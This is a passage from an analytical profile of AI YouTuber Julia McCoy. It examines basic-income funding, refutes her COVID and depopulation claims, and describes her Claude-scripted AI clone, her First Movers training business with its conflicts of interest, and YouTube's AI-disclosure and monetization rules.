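Suppose a US fund held $2 trillion, a little more than McCoy's figure for Norway, and paid out 4% a year. That would be $80 billion, or about $235 for each of roughly 340 million residents. Matching Alaska's $1,200 would take a fund of about $10 trillion, and paying everyone $1,000 a month would take one of about $102 trillion. For comparison, US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, a British magazine.

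Still, McCoy was early to an idea that leading politicians took up in 2026. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed a public wealth fund in April. Discussions with the administration included possible dividends for all American households, according to another Fortune report (2026). In a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported taking half the companies' stock.

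Stan noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that the government had no legal mechanism for such a plan. In July, Abdullahi described a much smaller transfer in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). At the $850 billion valuation, a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion. If that stake paid out 4% a year, each resident would receive about $5 annually. A 50% stake would provide about $50 each at the same rate.

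The best argument for a fund is that these amounts could grow a great deal if AI took over much of the country's work. AI shares might gain value as wages fell, so the fund would act as insurance. But this works only if the AI companies keep the gains as profit. If competition forces them to cut prices, most of the benefit will go to their customers, and the fund will have less to pay out.

Taxes could pay for UBI instead, but governments now raise much of their revenue from wages. Korinek thinks they would have to tax consumption, and eventually the AI systems themselves. UBI would also face political resistance. Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, California, ran an early US experiment that gave more than 100 low-income residents cash for two years. Cities in 35 states followed, but Republicans tried to ban such programs. By May 2026 the movement was "on life support", Smith wrote in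 *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* (2026).

### Basic income as surveillance

McCoy still expected UBI in 2026, but she no longer welcomed it. She told Povolni that the path to it would run through "the digital ID, total surveillance", and that people might end up owning nothing. She hoped that Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., would change this course, and said the United States had already left the United Nations. (It had withdrawn from some UN bodies, including the World Health Organization, but it was still a UN member.)

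Part of her worry is reasonable, because people without wages would depend on whoever controlled their payments, and a government could attach conditions or cut off its critics. It would also have to check identities so that nobody collected twice. But that doesn't require total surveillance, since Alaska has paid its dividend for more than forty years to residents who apply and show that they qualify. McCoy's own plan to put UBI payments on a blockchain could be more intrusive, because a public blockchain keeps a permanent record of every transaction.

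She went much further in the interview, tying basic income to her claims about COVID-19 and depopulation. She claimed that COVID-19 was a bioweapon, not a virus, that it was part of a "2030 agenda", and that the people behind AI saw a smaller population as the easier answer to mass unemployment.

The evidence contradicts what McCoy said about COVID-19. Laboratories around the world have isolated and sequenced the virus that causes it. Scientists still dispute whether the virus spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory, but an accidental escape would not be a plan to kill people, and US intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. McCoy also blamed the vaccines. They do have rare serious side effects, such as inflammation of the heart, but researchers estimate that they prevented millions of deaths.

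The UN's 2030 Agenda is a public list of development goals that includes ending hunger and reducing child deaths. McCoy credited Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, with the slogan about owning nothing and being happy, but the slogan comes from a 2016 forum video that drew on an essay by the Danish politician Ida Auken about life in an imagined future city.

McCoy used to argue against the depopulation theory. In *Beat The Scarcity Trap in a Post-AGI World*, an undated post from before the release of her book *Fluid*, she dismissed fears that AGI could become a tool for population control as "myths and misconceptions". She pointed out that the UN expected the world's population to grow to 9.7 billion by 2050.

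## The AI clone, the First Movers business and the criticism of both

Since early 2025, McCoy's viewers have mostly heard her forecasts from her AI clone. At first she stopped filming herself but still wrote the scripts. By early 2026, Claude was writing them.

### From news story to finished video

McCoy picks a topic from the AI news and takes it to a Claude project, a workspace where the model can consult instructions and documents that the user has saved. Hers contains her most popular material. She calls the project "trained", but the saved documents give Claude examples to imitate without retraining the model. Claude writes the script, McCoy makes "a few edits", and after that, she told Povolni, "I don't touch anything".

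A producer then turns the script into speech with ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service. McCoy made her synthetic voice by uploading two hours of her audiobooks, so the software could copy her rhythm and intonation as well as the sound of her voice. Software from HeyGen, a company that makes video avatars, generates the clone's face, with expressions, gestures and mouth movements to match the audio. In a customer story about McCoy, HeyGen reports that she spent more than 25 hours refining the recordings behind the clone. She recommends using the same microphone throughout and avoiding jump cuts.

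The producer also has to catch mispronunciations. McCoy's example was "perfect", which is stressed on the first syllable as an adjective and on the second as a verb. The clone sometimes picks the wrong one, so her team built tools to help.

Finally, the producers add effects and extra footage. They use Google's Veo to create a picture of McCoy and another program, Kling, to animate it. One result looks like an interview with *Entrepreneur* magazine, set in a studio where McCoy has never been.

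McCoy chooses the video's topic and approves the words, and the producers decide how it looks and sounds. In her account, nobody has the job of checking the facts, although her old editing routine at Content at Scale included that step. She may still check claims as she edits, but her mistakes about BMW's robots and the UN suggest that she is not a reliable final check.

McCoy has an advantage when the topic is a new tool. First Movers builds AI systems for clients, so she can ask her staff whether an impressive demonstration also works in a business. That experience is much less useful for predicting when superintelligence will arrive. The Claude project may not help either, because a collection of her most popular videos shows the model what attracted viewers, whether or not it turned out to be true.

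### How viewers reacted

McCoy introduced the clone in a December 2024 video, while she was comparing avatar programs and before illness stopped her from filming. The clone appeared at the start and middle of the video. McCoy herself appeared at the end and told viewers they had not been watching her. She says that the video kept people watching longer than almost anything else on the channel and that many went back to look again.

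HeyGen advertises "3.8x higher video engagement", probably referring to the same video. The number comes from one upload about o3, an OpenAI model announced that December, and the text of the story gives it as 3.8 times higher *views*. The video also had a click-through rate of 7.8% and an average viewing time of eight minutes.

These results are weak evidence of whether people like avatars. The click-through rate is the share of people who click on a video after seeing its title and thumbnail, so viewers decided to click before they saw the clone. The o3 model was big news, and the surprise ending gave people a reason to watch twice, but a surprise would not work every week. HeyGen, which sells the avatar software, does not report what happened next in its story.

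In January 2025, the clone began presenting regularly and the channel "just started to tank". Viewers wrote that they missed the real Julia, and many unsubscribed. McCoy told Povolni that she would probably have abandoned the clone if she had been well enough to film.

She dates the recovery to July 2025 and thinks people got used to the clone. The newsletter Natural 20 gave the same explanation that August, when it promoted an interview with her. That is plausible, but the viewers who most disliked the clone may also have left by then, and the software may have improved.

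The slump may not have been as deep as she remembers. In May 2025, two months before the supposed recovery, she wrote in First Movers' *massive R&D AI Labs update* that the clone's videos could reach "30k-90k in a day". But she was about to launch her training program, so she had an incentive to mention only the best days.

The growth since then is easier to confirm. CreatorDB counted 28,000 new subscribers in the 90 days to June 29, 2026, and put the channel's engagement rate at 8.9%, compared with a median of 1.5% for its category. Some viewers post hearts and declarations of love under every video. McCoy finds this funny and wonders whether they remember they are writing to an avatar.

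The clone did much worse without a script. McCoy said it was "hallucinating a bunch of times", or making things up, when the talk-show host Dr. Phil interviewed it live with her beside it, but she gave no examples. A live clone composes its answers on the spot, so neither she nor a producer can correct them first.

### Is Dr. McCoy a doctor?

The Dr. Phil Podcast's *AI Is Coming For You* billed her as "Dr. Julia McCoy", but her published biographies list no doctorate. In her newsletter, she says she dropped out of college at 19. According to an old author biography for Advanced Web Ranking, she left medical school at that age and was "solely self-taught" as an entrepreneur.

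The title "Dr." seems to have started with the clone. "We even named her Dr. McCoy," McCoy wrote in the May 2025 newsletter. The name may be a *Star Trek* joke, since the doctor on the *Enterprise* is also a McCoy, and in her podcast notes for February 27, 2025, she steers the USS *Enterprise* into the week's AI news. But not everyone will get the joke, and the podcast's billing shows how easily the title can move from the clone to McCoy herself.

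McCoy now spends most of her time on a second channel, Quantum Healing Mysteries, where she discusses the "frequency of water" and other ideas that she says doctors don't know about. Viewers who mistake her for a physician may trust these claims too much.

### What First Movers sells

The main product is First Movers AI Labs, an online school that opened on May 22, 2025. The first 50 members paid $150 a month. In June 2026, according to First Movers' *Stop Adapting to AI. Start Mastering It*, membership cost $250 a month and included more than 70 courses, live workshops, templates, ready-made bots and a voice tutor that imitates McCoy. Members can cancel at any time, but the company gives no refunds, even for technical problems.

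The company's custom AI systems start at $10,000, and McCoy has mentioned projects worth $60,000. Customers can also hire the clone. First Movers' *You have the AI tools. You're still doing everything manually* gives the fee as $4,000 for a ten-minute appearance. The clone has given a keynote on screen at a summit in Switzerland, with a script about the Swiss economy and job market.

McCoy gave Povolni monthly figures for most of the business in early 2026:

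| Source of income | Per month |
|---|---|
| YouTube ads | $9,000–15,000 |
| Sponsors | $30,000–40,000 |
| Labs memberships | About $100,000 |
| Custom AI systems | No current figure; the goal is $300,000–500,000 |

Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures, but the one for Labs is plausible. She also said she had 400 students, who would bring in $100,000 if each paid $250. The true figure would be a little lower because early members pay less. By June, the company claimed more than 500 active members and 3,000 "students trained". The larger number may include students from her earlier business, Content Hacker, which she says had 1,800.

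The total is less clear. McCoy said she was about halfway to her goal of $500,000 a month, which would leave roughly $100,000 for custom systems. But months later, the company's home page described a $200,000-a-month business, which would leave about $45,000 to $60,000 for them, or one large project a month.

Ads are a small part of the income. At 2 million views a month and $4.50 to $7.50 per thousand views, they bring in $9,000 to $15,000 a month. The channel is worth far more to McCoy as a way to find students and clients.

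Many of the courses teach people to build a business like hers. One is sold as the method that got her to $100,000 a month with two people, though she now employs five video producers as well as consultants. The results in the testimonials are more modest. One member gained 368 subscribers in three weeks and built seven bots, and another made more than 60 videos with his clone, but neither member says how much money this earned.

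### From warning to sales pitch

McCoy often followed a warning about jobs with an offer of help. In her podcast notes for March 7, 2025, after her forecast about HR and administrative jobs, she warned that businesses slow to adopt AI would crash, and ended by inviting companies to message her. On March 13, after the forecast about AI programmers, she asked readers to join the waiting list for Labs if they wanted to "prep for the AI revolution". The next day's notes, about surviving the transition to a post-labor economy, again advertised the training.

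Five of the ten notes dated from February 26 to March 14 promote something from First Movers, while those on government surveillance and on Sarah's life in 2030 do not.

McCoy has a financial interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon, because an early date helps to sell training. People who expect to lose their jobs in ten months may pay for the first course they find instead of taking their time to choose one. That interest doesn't make her forecast wrong, and she has certainly followed her own advice about automation.

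In June 2026, after the deadline had passed, First Movers was still telling visitors that their chance to become leaders was "closing much faster than you think". Under the heading "The Cost of Waiting is Real", it cited a Goldman Sachs projection that AI would affect 300 million full-time jobs. The bank's 2023 estimate was of work exposed to automation, and the bank expected AI to assist more of the people in those jobs than it replaced.

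McCoy responds to suspicions about money by saying that companies offer her about 20 sponsorships a week and that she declines 19 because she would not recommend their tools. Accepting one offer a week would be consistent with her sponsorship income if each paid roughly $7,000 to $9,000.

But this does not address her largest conflict of interest, selling the training herself. It also leaves some doubt about how she chooses topics. When Povolni asked what the channel covers, one of McCoy's examples was apparently a new feature from Hostinger, a web-hosting company that CreatorDB lists among her sponsors. She may well have covered the feature on its merits, but viewers would need to know about the relationship.

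HeyGen and First Movers promote each other. McCoy recommends HeyGen's avatars and teaches people to use them, and HeyGen has hosted a livestream in which one of her consultants explained how she built her audience.

McCoy reasoned that a $20 Claude subscription made Content at Scale, a $200 writing product, pointless. Models that are easier to use could do the same to Labs, a $250 membership that teaches people to use Claude. McCoy thinks businesses still need someone to "hold their hand", which is probably true for complicated systems but less convincing for writing a newsletter.

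### Is it still her work?

No prominent journalist or researcher appears to have published a detailed critique of McCoy. Most objections to her work come from comparing her statements with one another, or from wider complaints about AI-made videos.

She also has admirers, such as Scott Prentice, who in May 2025 praised the channel's "critical, non-hype perspective" and its use of real-world examples. His description is surprising because the channel had just announced the end of HR in its podcast notes, though the notes may have been more dramatic than the videos.

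McCoy responds to complaints about authenticity by saying that she tells viewers about the clone in all of her "300 plus videos". She also thinks the clone gives them something better than she could film herself, because she can spend her time thinking and give them "the best of my brain".

Most of her YouTube viewers hadn't heard by February 2026 that she had lost faith in an AGI utopia, which is a problem for that argument. People who present their own shows tend to reveal their doubts, even unintentionally, but a clone can keep reading optimistic scripts modeled on her old hits for as long as she lets it.

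Telling viewers about the clone also doesn't tell them who wrote the words. The channel called itself "100% AI clone, humanly-run", and Prentice, who quoted this description, still couldn't tell whether the material was fully AI-generated, though he liked it either way. A viewer who hears "I" in a forecast has some reason to ask whose opinion it is. In the notes for March 14, 2025, signed by both Julia and "Digital Twin McCoy", the speaker claims more than 20 years in tech, when McCoy was about 33.

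McCoy told Povolni that people should introduce an avatar as an avatar. But First Movers advertises its cloning course, which covers written posts as well as video, with the promise "Your audience won't know an AI wrote it." Content at Scale used to make a similar promise about its "undetectable" articles.

Some audiences care a lot about how much AI contributes to a creator's thinking. In August 2026, the science YouTuber Hank Green apologized for relying too much on ChatGPT (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm mortified'*). Viewers had become suspicious when he said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video. Green said that AI had not written the line, but that he was worried about how much he had used it earlier in the process (Scientific American, *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*).

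McCoy gives AI a much larger role than that, apparently with less trouble. Green's audience expected his own research, while hers came for AI news from a channel that advertises its clone. This suggests that people object most when AI replaces something they thought a person was doing. If so, McCoy's viewers might also accept scripts written by Claude, as long as she tells them Claude wrote them.

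Critics of AI video in general worry about quantity. They call repetitive videos made quickly with AI to collect views "AI slop." In Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*, Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media argues that mass production draws attention away from artists and photographers who work without AI. One of the article's examples is a student in the Philippines whose cartoon kitten videos earned $9,000 in his best month, about what McCoy makes from ads in a slow month.

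McCoy's videos have more substance than the kitten's adventures, and full-time producers work on them. But Koebler's complaint about volume still applies, because her channel uploads every day.

### YouTube's rules

YouTube allows AI presenters, but creators have to disclose realistic AI content. YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* lists three cases: making a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, altering footage of a real event or place, and generating a realistic scene that never happened. McCoy could argue that the first case doesn't apply because she approves everything the clone says, but the third clearly covers the invented studio interview.

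In May 2026, YouTube moved the label for realistic AI content in long videos directly below the player, where more people will see it. It also began adding the label automatically when its software detects such content that the creator hasn't disclosed. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) says that a label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings, so McCoy has little to lose by using it. YouTube now offers its own avatar tool and labels everything people make with it.

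YouTube's rules on payment are stricter. It does not let channels earn money from AI content that uses generic templates and seems mass-produced, unless the creators add their own insights. In July 2026, it published more detailed guidance. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) called this a tightening of the rules, but a YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that it was "not a new policy".

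McCoy's channel probably meets this standard as long as she chooses the topics and adds what First Movers has learned from its clients. It would be harder to defend if she stopped editing and let Claude produce variations on her popular older videos.

A second rule, which could cause her more trouble, bars channels from earning money from AI personas that present themselves as human experts and give advice on sensitive topics such as health, law, finance or politics. YouTube's first example is an AI "doctor" who recommends wellness remedies. McCoy's clone has a doctor's title, and she has used the channel to discuss basic income, government policy and, for a while, quantum healing.

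In her defense, the clone represents a real person and, by her account, always tells viewers that it is a clone. Reporting news about a policy is also different from giving advice. The rule does not specify how YouTube should treat a labeled clone of a real person, and there is no public sign that YouTube has applied the rule to McCoy.

Even if it did, she would directly lose only the ad income, which is less than a tenth of the $200,000 a month that First Movers claims to make. Sponsors pay her separately, and the clone could keep sending viewers to Labs.
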